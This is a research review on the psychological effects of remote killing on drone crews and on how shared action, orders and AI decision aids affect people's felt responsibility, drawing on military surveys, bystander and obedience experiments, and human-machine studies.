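Many American drone crews live at home, so a pilot might fire a missile in the afternoon and be at a child's football practice by evening. Norrholm and colleagues use "psychological whiplash" to describe the abrupt change from silent surveillance to attack during a mission, and people now use the phrase for the drive home as well. The long-term effects of this whiplash are unknown. Norrholm and colleagues also note that recent studies found the strongest predictors of distress to be overwork and a feeling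 that the work lacks meaning. Drone crews have also received little respect from other troops. When the Pentagon announced a medal for drone operators in 2013, soldiers called it the "Nintendo Medal", and the Pentagon soon withdrew it.

### Which events are hardest to live with

Air Force researchers interviewed 74 Predator and Reaper crew members about their emotional reactions to weapon strikes. They tested whether negative reactions were associated with age, marital status, years in the job, earlier combat deployments, the number of strikes, familiarity with the target, video quality and what happened on the mission. Only two factors were associated with a higher risk. Crew members who had witnessed civilian casualties were 1.91 times as likely to report negative reactions as those who had not, and those who had seen non-human collateral damage, such as a wrecked building that was not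 the target, were 1.94 times as likely.

These estimates are rough because the study included only 74 people. The 95 per cent confidence intervals run from about 1.1 to 3.3, so the real effect could be anything from slight to a threefold increase, and the study could easily have missed moderate effects of the other factors. Oddly, damaged property mattered as much as dead civilians. A likely reason is that crews see both as signs that the strike did something they did not intend, and one strike can cause both.

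A larger set of interviews had similar results. Campo, a US Air Force lieutenant colonel who had flown both F-16 fighters and Reapers, spoke to 111 pilots and sensor operators from 13 squadrons, all of whom had killed. Missions produced the most psychological reactions when friendly ground troops were in danger or when the strike harmed, or nearly harmed, civilians or property. Crews can therefore be shaken by harm they narrowly avoided, which casualty counts don't record.

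More than 20 per cent of the crew members had both positive and negative feelings about the same event, such as pride in having protected soldiers and discomfort at having killed to do it. How well prepared crew members felt affected their reaction to their first strike. Those who had trained for drones without first serving in another aircraft reacted worse than experienced aircrew, and former transport and reconnaissance pilots reacted worse than former fighter and bomber pilots. All 111 crew members rejected the idea that operating an armed drone is like playing a video game.

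About 4 per cent of the sample of 111, or four or five people, had at some point opted out of a strike to avoid killing, and half of these, perhaps two people, tried to hide it from their leaders. With so small a sample, the true share could be quite different, and people who had hidden a refusal from their commanders might also have hidden it from the interviewer, who was a senior officer. Even so, the finding shows that some crew members use their power to stop an attack, and that some of them do not feel able to say so.

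Campo also asked whether squadrons socialised after missions. Crew members whose squadrons usually did not were more than three times as likely to report a negative emotional response to their first strike. Talking to colleagues may help people make sense of what they have done, as the model of Litz and colleagues would predict. But squadrons that socialise may also have better leaders or more manageable shifts, and people who enjoy their colleagues' company may remember their first strike less negatively. A trial that assigned some squadrons to regular gatherings would help separate these explanations.

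The 2019 survey is evidence that felt responsibility matters for PTSD as well as for guilt. *Combat and operational risk factors for post-traumatic stress disorder symptom criteria* reports that the more often operators felt they shared responsibility for the injury or death of bystanders, the more likely they were to meet the symptom criteria. This held whether or not anyone had expected the bystanders to be at risk, even though operators who knew of the danger beforehand had presumably had some time to come to terms with it.

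### The Air Force study of moral injury

Most of this research concerns PTSD or emotional reactions in general. In August 2026, Colon Rivera and colleagues presented a study that used the Moral Injury Events Scale to measure moral injury itself in about 375 US Air Force drone personnel. They asked how often people had encountered 16 kinds of remote combat event, which fell into six groups: friendly forces, enemy forces, non-combatants, violent acts, the use of weapons, and a sense of responsibility. They also asked how much support people received from colleagues and leaders.

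The researchers then ran 128 analyses, one for each combination of the 16 events, the two sources of support and four moral injury scores (witnessing, self, betrayal and the total). In each, they estimated how strongly the event and the support were related to moral injury, and whether support weakened the event's effect. Combat events were about twice as strongly related to moral injury as support was. Events involving non-combatants and events that evoked a sense of responsibility had the largest effects.

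These results agree with the interviews, but part of the agreement may come from the questionnaire. The effects were strongest for the witnessing score, and anyone who has watched civilians die is likely to score higher there, with or without lasting distress. Events that evoked responsibility were also linked most clearly to the witnessing score, which is more surprising. If guilt follows from one's own part in a death, the largest effect would be expected on the self score. Perhaps crew members who feel responsible for a death often see it as a wrong the whole team committed.

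Leader support was mainly related to betrayal. People who felt supported by their leaders were less likely to feel betrayed, and the researchers recommend training leaders accordingly. This is reasonable advice, but the two measures overlap here too. The betrayal measure partly covers whether leaders have let the person down, so an airman who is angry with a commander will give negative answers on both.

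There was some sign that leader support also softened the effect of events with non-combatants, but the pattern was inconsistent. In some analyses support seemed to protect people, and in others its effect changed as they encountered more combat. Colon Rivera and colleagues suggest that well-supported people might feel worse about disappointing colleagues and leaders they value. They also suggest that the people who had the most morally injurious experiences may already have left the Air Force, in which case the survey would have missed them.

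### Closeness through the camera

Soldiers have usually found it easier to kill from further away, in part because distance hides the victim. A Reaper crew may be 7,000 miles from its target but can see him hang out his washing. In Army Times' *DOD ordered to study mental health impacts among military drone pilots* (2026), the psychiatry researcher Seth Norrholm describes crews who follow someone for weeks, months or sometimes years. They watch him eat with his family and play football, and may then receive the order to kill him the next day. Some writers use the term "cognitive combat intimacy" for this attachment to a target who doesn't know the crew exists.

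Norrholm and colleagues describe a sensor operator they call Tom, who had watched a man in the Middle East for several weeks before his crew received permission to fire on the man's house. Tom guided the missile in. Afterwards the crew saw a wounded man come out of the back of the ruined building carrying a toddler who was not moving. Tom had nightmares and intrusive memories of the child's body, felt intense guilt, and began to avoid birthday parties and cookouts where there would be children.

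The two interview studies that tested whether long surveillance harms drone crews found no support for the idea. Campo saw no appreciable difference in reactions between crews who had tracked a target for a long time and those who had not. In the other study, familiarity with the target did not predict negative reactions among the 74 crew members. High-definition video made no difference in either study.

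Several explanations could reconcile this with what crews say. Long watching may make a target seem more human, but it may also give the crew evidence that he builds bombs. Norrholm and colleagues cite Phelps, who wrote *On Killing Remotely*, for the idea that crews are less reluctant to kill when the target seems to deserve it. Long watching should also reduce the chance of hitting the wrong person. These effects could cancel each other out on average while leaving a few people like Tom badly affected. Tom's worst memories, by his account, are of the child and the aftermath, which he could have seen after a ten-minute mission. There is better evidence that crews are harmed by seeing a strike go wrong than by getting to know the target.

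### Pilots, sensor operators and analysts

Studies differ on which members of a drone crew suffer most. Campo found more negative reactions among sensor operators than among pilots, which seems plausible, since sensor operators watch the missile hit. But in a 2022 study by Bufford and others, summarised by Norrholm and colleagues, the psychologically healthy group contained more sensor operators, while the distressed group contained more imagery analysts and more pilots who carried out strikes. The two results may be compatible, because Campo asked about reactions to killing, and a sensor operator could react strongly to a strike and still be in good health a year later.

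Phelps argues that the person who releases the weapon bears most of the burden because they feel the most ownership of the death. In the supporting data, from 254 airmen, the reported figures for psychological trauma are 73 per cent for those who deployed weapons, 11 per cent for those who assisted and 11 per cent for intelligence staff who watched. These add up to 95 per cent, so they look like shares of one group rather than separate rates for each role. If so, the 73 per cent may only reflect that most of the people in the sample had fired weapons.

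Xue and colleagues state with some confidence that crews who carry out strikes feel more guilt and shame than crews who only do surveillance. One of the two sources they cite, the Army study by Nelson and colleagues, did not compare the two roles. The claim may be right, but it needs better evidence.

Imagery analysts never fire weapons, so their symptoms help show how much harm watching can do by itself. In an anonymous Air Force survey, intelligence operators who watched live combat video had more general distress than other staff in the same units, but almost the same rate of PTSD symptoms (2.5 per cent against 2 per cent). Some of the damage may appear late, and surveys of serving personnel would miss much of it. Tennies (2019) reports that analysts in the Air Force's intelligence network had a higher risk of substance abuse, and that some had insomnia, depression or nightmares up to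 three years after they left the military.

Someone who only watches recordings can feel guilty too. Norrholm and colleagues describe a woman they call Jane, who investigated possible errors in drone missions by watching the same footage again and again. After three years she became irritable and withdrawn. She later had nightmares about being present at the events, and she felt significant guilt, although she had taken no part in the missions. When clinicians told her she had PTSD, she said she couldn't have it because she had "just watched videos". She improved after a few months of therapy.

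Jane is only one case, and the authors do not say exactly what she felt guilty about. But her case shows that someone can feel guilty without operating the controls, which is relevant to anyone whose job is to review what a machine has done.

Some of the worst moments for crews come when they cannot act, such as when they see friendly soldiers under fire but have run out of missiles, lack permission to shoot or cannot get a clear line to the enemy. Norrholm and colleagues report survivor's guilt among pilots in this position and suggest it may differ from the usual kind because the pilots feel they had so much control and were so safe. The 2019 survey fits this account, since watching enemy forces kill civilians predicted PTSD symptoms even though the crew had not caused the deaths. The Canadian finding about facing a threat without being able to respond also fits.

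### Why Ukrainian operators may differ

Almost all of these studies concern Americans who flew large drones from a safe base. In *UAV Operators' Return to Civilian Life*, Skorokhod, Zlobina and Kudelia (2026) instead interviewed Ukrainian veterans of drone units, between March and June 2026, for Veteran Hub, an organisation that supports veterans. One 39-year-old veteran rejected the comparison with computer games and said of flying towards the enemy, "You feel it physically." The drone took off from the veteran's own position and crossed houses, ravines and rivers to reach enemy ground, and the veteran felt as if they were flying themselves, with wings instead of legs.

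Skorokhod and colleagues warn that findings from abroad may not apply in Ukraine. The crews in foreign studies were safe while they flew, were not defending their own country, and used different aircraft in a different way. Each of these differences could change the moral and psychological effects of the work. An operator who is stopping an invasion may find it easier to justify killing, which should reduce guilt, but may also come under fire and lose friends, which should increase the fear-based symptoms of PTSD. Ukrainian operators at the front do not have to move between combat and family life each day, but they also cannot go home at night.

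Small attack drones also change what the operator sees. The pilot of a drone that explodes on impact may watch the victim's face come closer until the picture cuts out, then launch another drone a few minutes later. It is unclear whether this is better or worse for the pilot than watching the aftermath at length, as Reaper crews do, and researchers cannot tell from studies of those crews.

### From drone crews to supervisors of autonomous weapons

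Better figures on American crews should be available soon. Congress used its defence act for fiscal year 2026 to order the Pentagon to assess how common PTSD, depression, anxiety, burnout and moral injury are among drone pilots and people who analyse combat imagery or make targeting assessments. According to Army Times, the Pentagon must compare these groups with conventional combat aircrew and with troops in non-combat flying roles. It must also examine shift work, isolation, remote witnessing of killing and exposure to civilian casualties. The report is due to the House and Senate armed services committees by the end of December 2026, and DefenseScoop (2025) notes that the results must be unclassified.

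The Pentagon's study should fix some of the weaknesses of the earlier research. Including analysts lets it compare people who watch with people who fire, and choosing two comparison groups in advance can avoid some of the confusion in the reviews. Its results will still depend on whether people whose careers are at risk answer honestly.

Neither the requirements that Army Times lists nor the published studies of crews cover how much of the targeting was done by software. The crew members who felt responsible for a death shared that responsibility with other people, whom they could usually hear on a headset, rather than with software.

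A Reaper crew may spend days on a single target, whereas an officer using targeting software might approve dozens in one shift. The finding that the number of strikes did not predict negative reactions comes from 74 people who worked at the slower pace, so it may not apply to people working at the faster one.

The clearest finding about drone crews is that civilian harm is the hardest thing to live with. This also depends on the crew knowing about the harm. Tom saw the child on his screen within moments of the explosion. A supervisor whose weapon sends back no pictures might hear of a child's death from an investigator months later, or never hear of it. Researchers have not yet studied people who find out this way what they approved.

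## How shared action weakens the feeling of responsibility

Several people share the work of a Reaper drone strike. When people act as a group in this way, each can feel less responsible for the result, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. People can also shift the feeling of responsibility onto an authority who directed the act, which is called displacement of responsibility.

People who cite the research on shared action often confuse three claims: that people who share an act feel less responsible for it, that they behave worse, and that they actually are less responsible. Experimenters can test the first by asking people how they feel and the second by watching what they do, but no experiment can settle the third, which is a moral and legal question.

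### The seizure experiment

In 1964 a man murdered Kitty Genovese outside her home in New York, and the press reported that 38 neighbours had watched and done nothing. Historians have since questioned that account (Barleben and O'Mahony, *Bystander Effect*), but it led to one of the best-known experiments in psychology.

For *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, Darley and Latané (1968) put each student alone in a small room to discuss college life with other students over an intercom. Only one microphone worked at a time, and all the other voices were recordings. In one recording, a man mentioned that he was prone to seizures. On his second turn he began to stammer, choked, begged for help and, after about two minutes, fell silent. The researchers timed how long the student took to leave the room and report the emergency.

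The main comparison involved 52 women. Of the 13 who thought they alone could hear the man, 85 per cent reported the seizure before his voice cut out. The share was 62 per cent among the 26 who thought one other person was listening, and 31 per cent among the 13 who thought four others were. Average response times rose from 52 seconds to 93 and then 166 across the three groups.

Darley and Latané suggested three reasons. The duty to help is spread over everyone present, and so is the blame for not helping. Each person may also assume that somebody else has already gone for help, and can believe this without feeling any less responsible. Darley and Latané wrote that the presence of others had reduced feelings of personal responsibility, but reported no measure of those feelings. The students said they had been aware of the other listeners but that this had not affected what they did.

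So the experiment is good evidence that people act less when others are present, but only indirect evidence about why. The students who stayed in their rooms were still concerned. Many had trembling hands and asked the experimenter whether the man was all right. Darley and Latané thought these students were still trying to decide whether to help.

The man was more likely to get help than the 31 per cent figure suggests. If each of five listeners has a 31 per cent chance of reporting the seizure, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.69⁵, or about 84 per cent, which is almost the same as with a single listener. But the larger group was slower to respond. By 45 seconds, about half of the lone listeners had gone for help and nobody in the largest group had, and a crew with a missile in the air may have less time than that.

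### Meta-analysis and street cameras

Later experiments mostly confirmed the result. Barleben and O'Mahony cite a 1981 review in which people helped more often when alone in 48 of 56 comparisons. *The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) combined 105 effects from more than 7,700 participants and found that the presence of others modestly reduced helping, by about a third of a standard deviation.

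The effect was weaker in dangerous emergencies and when the bystanders knew each other. In an earlier experiment by Fischer, reported in The Psychologist, participants saw a man begin to attack a woman. When he was small and thin, 50 per cent of those sitting alone went to help, compared with 6 per cent of those sitting with another person. When he was large and brutal, the figures were 44 and 40 per cent. Fischer and colleagues think people recognise dangerous emergencies sooner and are more aroused by them.

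Footage of real conflicts gives an even more favourable picture of bystanders. *Would I be Helped?*, by Philpot, Liebst and colleagues, analysed 219 public conflicts recorded by street cameras in Britain, the Netherlands and South Africa. At least one bystander tried to calm things down or help the victim in 90.9 per cent of them, and each additional bystander raised the odds of someone intervening by about 10 per cent.

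This contradicts Darley and Latané less directly than it seems to. Philpot and colleagues counted whether anyone helped, and a larger crowd contains more possible helpers. On average, fewer than four of about 16 bystanders stepped in. The footage cannot show whether the same people would have done more if they had been alone.

Few bystander studies measure both the feeling of responsibility and the action. *Willingness to help women victims of intimate partner violence* comes close, though it measures intended rather than actual behaviour. Spanish participants read about a man's violence towards his partner. The 806 who imagined being the only witness gave the bystander's responsibility an average rating of 5.45, and the 752 who imagined other witnesses gave it 5.14, a real but tiny difference. Imagining other witnesses seemed to weaken responsibility a little, but it did not measurably change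 participants' willingness to call the police or help the victim. However, people who imagine an emergency may overestimate their own courage.

Members of a drone crew can talk to one another, which should help limit the diffusion of responsibility. The students on the intercom could not, and Darley and Latané thought that communication might have counteracted the effect. A sensor operator who sees a child can say so over the headset, and everyone else then knows that somebody has spoken. The risk is greater for an analyst at another site who sees something odd and assumes that the people closer to the decision have seen it too.

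### Helping someone else do harm

Experiments in which people hurt somebody together are closer to a strike team's situation than bystander studies are, because team members contribute to the harm, while bystanders fail to prevent harm that they did not start.

In *The Perils of Obedience*, the psychologist Stanley Milgram describes the most famous experiment on obedience, which he ran at Yale University in the early 1960s. An experimenter told each participant to test another man's memory and give him a stronger electric shock after every mistake, up to 450 volts. The man was an actor and received no shocks, but the participant heard him shout and complain about his heart until he stopped answering. In the basic version, 25 of 40 participants continued to 450 volts.

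In a lesser-known variant, the participant only read out the test questions while someone working for Milgram pressed the switches. This time 37 of 40 continued to the end. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) combined 21 versions of the experiment, with 740 participants, and found that this indirect role still predicted obedience after adjusting for other differences between versions.

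Only one of the 21 versions tested indirectness, however, and it gave the participant both a different job and the company of people who were going along with the experiment. Company can't easily explain the whole result, because in another version two such companions urged the participant to obey, and 29 of 40 did. Full obedience also required less of participants in the indirect version, who read out questions while another person gave the shocks instead of pressing the switch 30 times themselves.

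Two of Milgram's participants did not want to be responsible if anything happened to the man they believed they were shocking, but they acted on this worry differently. A medical technician he calls Gretchen Brandt stopped at 210 volts. Fred Prozi, who was unemployed and more visibly upset, tried to hand the responsibility to the experimenter. He asked whether the experimenter accepted all of it, was told yes, and continued to 450 volts.

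Milgram proposed that people under authority can enter an "agentic state", in which they see themselves as carrying out somebody else's wishes and no longer feel fully responsible. *Participant concerns for the Learner in a Virtual Reality replication* calls this explanation "increasingly unconvincing", while Grzyb and Dolinski (2025) defend it in *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner*. There are also doubts about the experiments themselves, because many participants seem to have suspected a trick and recordings show that the experimenter often pressed participants harder than his script allowed.

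Milgram later asked participants to divide responsibility for the man's suffering between the experimenter, the man and themselves. Those who had obeyed to the end gave the experimenter only slightly more than they gave themselves. This seems to count against Milgram's theory of the agentic state, but Grzyb and Dolinski reply that people may have felt differently while they were pressing the switches. If so, displacing responsibility might make it easier for people to do harm without protecting them from guilt afterwards.

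Grzyb and Dolinski also tried to make people feel more responsible. In their shortened version of the experiment, which stopped at the tenth switch, 40 participants taught the other man the material before testing him, and 40 only tested him. Seventy-eight per cent of the teachers went on to the tenth switch, against 90 per cent of the examiners. That difference could be due to chance, but the experimenter also had to prompt the teachers more often. This is weak evidence that people hesitate more when they are involved earlier in the process. If they do, an officer who joins an attack only when it is time to approve it might hesitate less than one involved from the start.

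### Bandura's account

The psychologist Albert Bandura (1999), in *Moral Disengagement in the Perpetration of Inhumanities*, offered a wider theory of how decent people do harm. Most people have moral standards and reproach themselves when they break them. Bandura argued that this self-reproach has to be activated, and that people have many ways of preventing this, which he called moral disengagement.

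People can disengage at several points. They can redescribe the act by giving it a noble purpose or a bland name. They can play down the damage, or blame and dehumanise the victim. Displacement and diffusion make people feel less responsible for their own part in the act. A pilot who thinks "the commander approved it" is displacing responsibility, and an analyst who thinks "six of us looked at that video" is diffusing it. Both can still believe that killing civilians is wrong.

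Bandura also thought that considerate people can contribute to something terrible when the labour is divided. In what he called "disconnected subdivision of functions", each person does a small task that seems harmless by itself. For example, one person labels a building, another updates a list, and a third matches a weapon to an entry on the list, and none of these tasks feels much like killing.

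The theory can explain Prozi's question, but it is hard to test against rival theories. Someone who says "the commander approved it" may be disengaging by making an excuse, or may be fairly describing who made the decision. The difference matters for supervision because a person who is making excuses may also stop checking.

### Measuring the sense of agency

People's answers about how responsible they feel can be misleading, because they know what they ought to say. Some researchers therefore use people's judgements of time to measure the sense of agency, which is the feeling of causing an action and its effects.

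The participant presses a key, hears a tone typically 200, 500 or 800 milliseconds later, and then estimates the delay. People tend to give shorter estimates when they pressed the key voluntarily than when a magnetic pulse to the brain made the finger move. Psychologists call this shortening intentional binding and take a shorter estimate to mean a stronger sense of agency.

The measure is disputed. People might link a keypress and a tone closely in time because one causes the other, without any special feeling of authorship. Orders could also disturb people's sense of time by distracting them. The results often disagree with what people report, so researchers have to decide which to believe. Even if the measure captures agency, it does so for an event lasting less than a second, whereas a veteran's guilt about a strike can last for decades and depends on what the veteran believes about it.

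### Whether responsibility passes to the person giving orders

Emilie Caspar and her colleagues used this measure to study obedience with real shocks and no deception. In their first experiments, published in 2016, people who hurt another participant on an experimenter's orders gave longer time estimates than people who chose freely, said they felt less responsible, and showed a weaker brain response to the tone. The researchers call this the "coercion effect", although nobody threatened the participants.

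In *Only giving orders?*, Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard (2018) then asked whether the lost agency passes to the person in charge. They tested women in groups of three, who took turns as commander, agent and victim. The agent had two keys. One gave the victim a painful but tolerable shock and earned the agent five cents. The other gave no shock and no money. A tone followed either key. In one condition, the agent chose freely while the commander watched. In the other, the commander chose and told the agent which key to press, and both earned five cents for each shock.

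The 35 women in the analysis estimated the delay at 437 milliseconds on average when they were agents choosing freely and 487 when they were agents under orders, a difference of about 0.7 of a standard deviation. Commanders estimated it at 477 milliseconds when they gave the orders and 475 when they only watched, so deciding what the agent did gave them no more sense of agency than watching.

Their own ratings of responsibility were quite different. They rated themselves 89 per cent responsible as free agents, 81.5 per cent as commanders and 41 per cent as agents under orders. The ratings for commander and obedient agent add up to more than 120 per cent, whereas they would add up to about 100 if two people were dividing a fixed amount of responsibility. On this measure, people rated themselves less responsible when they acted under orders, but responsibility did not disappear from the pair.

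Caspar and colleagues suspect that commanders gave high ratings because they knew they should feel responsible. They may be right, but someone who later concludes "I decided this" may feel guilty regardless of how they perceived time when it happened. The ratings are therefore probably a better guide to a commander's later distress than the perception of time.

Commanders in the first experiment gave spoken orders and pressed no key, which might by itself explain their weak sense of agency. So in a second experiment, with 31 women, commanders sent their orders by pressing a key. Agents again estimated longer delays when following orders (413 milliseconds) than when choosing freely (372 milliseconds). Commanders' estimates still did not differ between conditions, but this result is less certain because the delay they judged was longer and more variable. Caspar later ran a version in which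 a robot carried out the orders.

The second experiment also varied how much control the commander had. Commanders rated themselves 90 per cent responsible when the agent had to obey them. The rating fell to 64 per cent when the computer passed on a random order whatever key they pressed, and to 42 per cent when the agent was free to disobey. Ratings therefore partly followed commanders' real influence, but those whose choice made no difference still felt substantially responsible.

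It is less clear that giving orders made people crueller. Out of 60 opportunities, the women in the first experiment ordered an average of 31.6 shocks as commanders and gave 29.2 as free agents. In the second experiment the pattern reversed, with averages of 31.3 as commanders and 36.3 as free agents. Caspar and colleagues suggest that free agents gave more shocks because the victim could no longer tell who had made the decision, so free agents could let the victim think it was the commander. They proposed this explanation after seeing the result, and it still needs to be tested.

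### Cadets, officers and privates

Soldiers spend years following orders, so they might respond differently from students. *The effect of military training on the sense of agency* (Caspar, Lo Bue and colleagues, 2020) compared several groups of Belgian men. The experiment used the same kind of shocks, and the experimenter gave the orders.

The first study compared 39 civilian students with 38 first-year officer cadets. The civilians showed the usual coercion effect, of about 0.6 standard deviations. The cadets did not, because their estimates were long even when they chose freely. It made no difference whether a scientist in ordinary clothes or an officer in uniform gave the orders.

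The second study compared 28 new cadets, 30 senior cadets with about five years of officer training, and 27 privates who had served for about as long. New cadets and privates again gave similar estimates whether or not they were under orders. Like the civilians, the senior cadets seemed to have a stronger sense of agency when they were free to choose. Their brains also responded strongly to the tone in both conditions, while the privates' responses were weak in both.

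Caspar and colleagues suggest that living under orders weakens the sense of agency and that training officers to be accountable can restore it. Their evidence is weak because they compared different men at a single point in time and did not follow anyone through training. The groups also differed in education, since the senior cadets had master's degrees and privates needed only an elementary school certificate. The senior cadets' advantage over the new cadets on the time estimates was not statistically significant.

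This explanation also has trouble accounting for the first-year cadets. The researchers tested those in the first study at the beginning of the programme, so a short exposure to military life would have had to change them noticeably. They might have been different before they joined, but the researchers looked for personality traits that could explain the result and found none.

The senior cadets' time estimates differed from the privates' when they chose freely, but officer training made no clear difference under orders. An officer trained this way might take more ownership of personal decisions and still feel less like the author of an act that a superior had ordered.

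### Feeling, acting and being responsible

The studies support the first two claims to different degrees, and several test only one of them.

| Study | Did people feel less responsible? | Did people behave worse? |
|---|---|---|
| Darley and Latané | No measure reported | Yes, fewer reported the seizure, and more slowly |
| *Willingness to help women victims of intimate partner violence* | Slightly | No clear change in what they said they would do |
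| Milgram's assistant variant, in Haslam and colleagues | No ratings reported | Yes, more continued to the end |
| Caspar and colleagues, 2018 | Yes for those obeying; commanders still rated themselves highly responsible | Mixed, with opposite results in two experiments |
| Caspar and colleagues, 2020 | Weaker sense of agency under orders in civilians and senior cadets only | Untested, since almost nobody disobeyed |

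The evidence that feeling less responsible makes people behave worse is therefore weaker than people often assume. The experiments that most clearly found worse behaviour did not measure how responsible people felt. In those that measured the feeling best, behaviour hardly changed or changed in both directions. A person who feels less responsible may plausibly take less care, but none of these studies showed that sharing an action weakens the feeling of responsibility and that this in turn makes behaviour worse.

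People who share an act sometimes feel less responsible because they are less responsible. The commander whose keypress made no difference to the order had less to answer for than one whose choice decided it. But the feeling is sometimes mistaken. The experimenter's promise to take responsibility did not change what Prozi believed he was doing to the man in the next room. Each student in the seizure experiment could have walked down the corridor to help just as easily with four other people listening as with none.

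### From students to trained crews

The volunteers in Caspar's experiments had felt the shocks they gave, and the person they shocked had consented and would soon change places with them. A strike, by contrast, kills people who have not consented. The higher stakes could make a crew member much more aware of their own part, as danger seems to do for bystanders, or could equally give them a stronger reason to look for someone else to hold responsible. The laboratory results do not show which is more likely.

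Crews also know one another, train for the task and can object aloud, which should reduce diffusion. But they work within a real chain of command, and refusing can damage a career, whereas a volunteer who refuses to give a shock loses five cents. Campo's interviews suggest that some crew members hide their refusals.

The laboratory findings are most useful for showing the direction of an effect, such as the drop in felt responsibility among people who follow orders, but the size of the effect could be quite different in a trained crew. The experiments lasted minutes or hours, so they can't show how people feel about the act years later. In the 2019 Air Force survey, shared responsibility was linked to PTSD symptoms, which gives some reason to doubt that sharing responsibility protects operators. However, the survey did not compare these operators with people who had felt solely responsible.

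## Felt responsibility when the other party is a machine

A member of a Reaper crew shares a strike with other people, any of whom might object, refuse or take some of the blame. An operator working with software may feel more responsible if they treat it as a tool, like a rifle, because they have nobody to share responsibility with, and less responsible if they treat it as a colleague or a superior. Experiments have found both effects, and which one occurs seems to depend on how much of the decision the machine leaves to the person.

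### Giving orders to a robot

Caspar's earlier experiments measured how responsible people felt for shocks that someone else gave on their orders. In *Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary*, Caspar, Ioumpa and colleagues (2022) sometimes replaced that person with a robot. The participant pressed a button marked "shock" or "no shock", then watched on video as the person or robot pressed the matching button. The video also showed the hand of a volunteer in another room, which twitched if a mildly painful shock arrived. Each shock earned the participant five euro cents. Sometimes participants decided freely and sent their order to a human or to the robot. At other times the experimenter decided, and participants only passed the order on to a human.

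In the first study, which had 38 people in the analysis, participants rated themselves 82 per cent responsible when they commanded the robot and 81 per cent when they commanded the human. In a second study of 48 people, the ratings were 86 per cent with the robot and 76 per cent with the human. Participants who only passed on an order rated themselves 56 per cent responsible in both studies.

So people still felt responsible when the robot carried out the order, and they may have felt more responsible than when a human did. Caspar and colleagues suggest that people can share responsibility with a human helper but not with a simple machine. In the second study, one electrical brain response to the victim's pain was also stronger when the robot carried out the order. Estimates of the delay between keypress and tone, the indirect measure of the sense of agency, did not differ between the robot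 and the human.

The robot in these studies only pressed whichever button the participant chose, so it was more like a guided missile than like software that proposes targets. An officer who approves a proposed target may have more in common with the participants who passed on an order, because someone or something else first chose the action. If the software's proposals feel like orders, the 56 per cent figure may be a better guide than the 86 per cent figure. But a person gave the orders in the experiment, and participants might not have deferred to a machine in the same way.

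Feeling more responsible did not lead people to order fewer shocks on average. In the second study, they ordered about 22.5 out of a possible 60 whether a human or a robot carried them out. However, individuals who felt more responsible did order fewer shocks (r = −.39, or about 15 per cent of the variation). This is one of the few direct links between the feeling and the behaviour, but participants rated their responsibility after ordering the shocks, so those who had ordered many had a good reason to play down their own part.

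In each study, 10 participants acting as intermediaries refused to pass on at least some of the experimenter's orders to give a shock, while the robot obeyed every order it received.

### Telling a computer what to do

*Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* (Didion, Garaialde and Coyle, 2026) examines what happens when a computer responds to an instruction and then causes a further event. In the main experiment, 47 people played an online game in which a ghost moved left or right to win or lose points. The player pressed a key, a synthetic voice announced a direction, and the ghost moved that way. In some rounds the player chose the direction with an arrow key, while in others the player pressed the space bar and the computer chose at random.

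Players underestimated the delay between their keypress and the voice, which is the usual sign of a sense of agency. They did not underestimate the delay between the voice and the ghost's movement, and choosing the direction made no difference to either estimate. But when asked whether they had caused the movement, players mostly said yes if they had chosen the direction and mostly said no if they had pressed the space bar, even when the random move won them points.

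The timing result is weaker than it sounds because the delay before the ghost moved began with the computer's voice, not an action by the player, and players never moved the ghost directly for comparison. Their answers about causing the movement are more informative. But players who could choose steered towards the points 99 per cent of the time, so the experiment can't show whether people also accept responsibility for a bad result they chose.

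Didion and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to autonomous command and control systems. If they do, an operator could feel detached while approving a strike and later decide that they had caused it. In the model of Litz and colleagues, guilt or shame comes from how a person explains the event afterwards.

### When only one option is left

In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) tested how restricting a supervisor's choices affects felt responsibility. They recruited volunteers online to oversee an autonomous delivery drone and analysed data from 274 of them. Each volunteer watched ten 40-second flight videos. In every video the drone ran into trouble, such as bad weather or a broken camera, and an alarm signalled the volunteer to take over. Ten seconds later the video stopped and six possible actions appeared. The volunteer had up to seven seconds to choose one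 or reject them all.

A simulated AI system greyed out actions that it classed as unsafe. Depending on their group, volunteers had six, four, two or one action to choose from in every round. The system never removed the right answer, but in the tenth round every action led to a crash, so that everyone would fail at least once. The volunteers then rated how far they agreed that they, the AI system and its developer were morally responsible.

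Volunteers with one option felt less responsible than everyone else. Those with two options felt about as responsible as those with four or six. Faas and colleagues conclude that a system can remove bad options without weakening felt responsibility, as long as the person still has a meaningful choice.

The volunteers' ratings of the developer did not change. The paper's summary also reports no change in ratings of the AI system, but its results include a statistically significant difference between the groups with one and six options. In either case, people do not seem to have been dividing a fixed amount of blame, because those with one option blamed themselves less without blaming the developer more than the others did.

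Lack of choice may not explain the whole drop. Volunteers with one option also chose correctly more often in the first nine rounds, so they had caused fewer crashes by the time they answered the questions. Accuracy, like felt responsibility, did not differ significantly among the groups with two, four and six options. Some of the volunteers with one option may have felt less responsible because they had a better record.

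Volunteers with several options felt more responsible for the last crash than those with one, although nobody could have prevented it. Those with several options had no way of knowing that every other button would also have failed. Felt responsibility seems to have depended on whether volunteers could imagine having chosen differently.

Volunteers with a single option could reject it, but did so in only 22 of about 700 decisions. Rejecting it could not save the drone, so Faas and colleagues call this a pseudo-choice. Refusing a strike is usually a more meaningful choice, since the crew can often keep watching a target they have not attacked. An officer who can only approve or refuse may therefore feel more responsible than the volunteers with one option did. Missile defence is closer to the experiment, because an officer who refuses to fire may lose the ship.

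### Cadets with an AI adviser

The experiments closest to lethal supervision used Belgian officer cadets. In *Fire! Do Not Fire!*, Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2023) asked 31 of them to play drone operators on a simulated battlefield. The cadet saw a radar display with 2,500 cells. A hundred were light grey, each representing ten allied soldiers, and in two-thirds of the rounds one white cell represented an enemy. If the cadet left the enemy alone, five allies would die. An attack would kill the enemy but probably also harm any allies fewer than five empty cells away. In some rounds the cadets had no help. In others, the system gave them information about the enemy and the risk to allies, or recommended a decision.

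*Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025) used a similar task to compare an aggressive AI adviser, a conservative one and no adviser. The AI's advice influenced the cadets' decisions in the morally difficult rounds. The cadets said they felt less responsible with either adviser than with none, but their time estimates indicated a stronger sense of agency in the morally difficult rounds.

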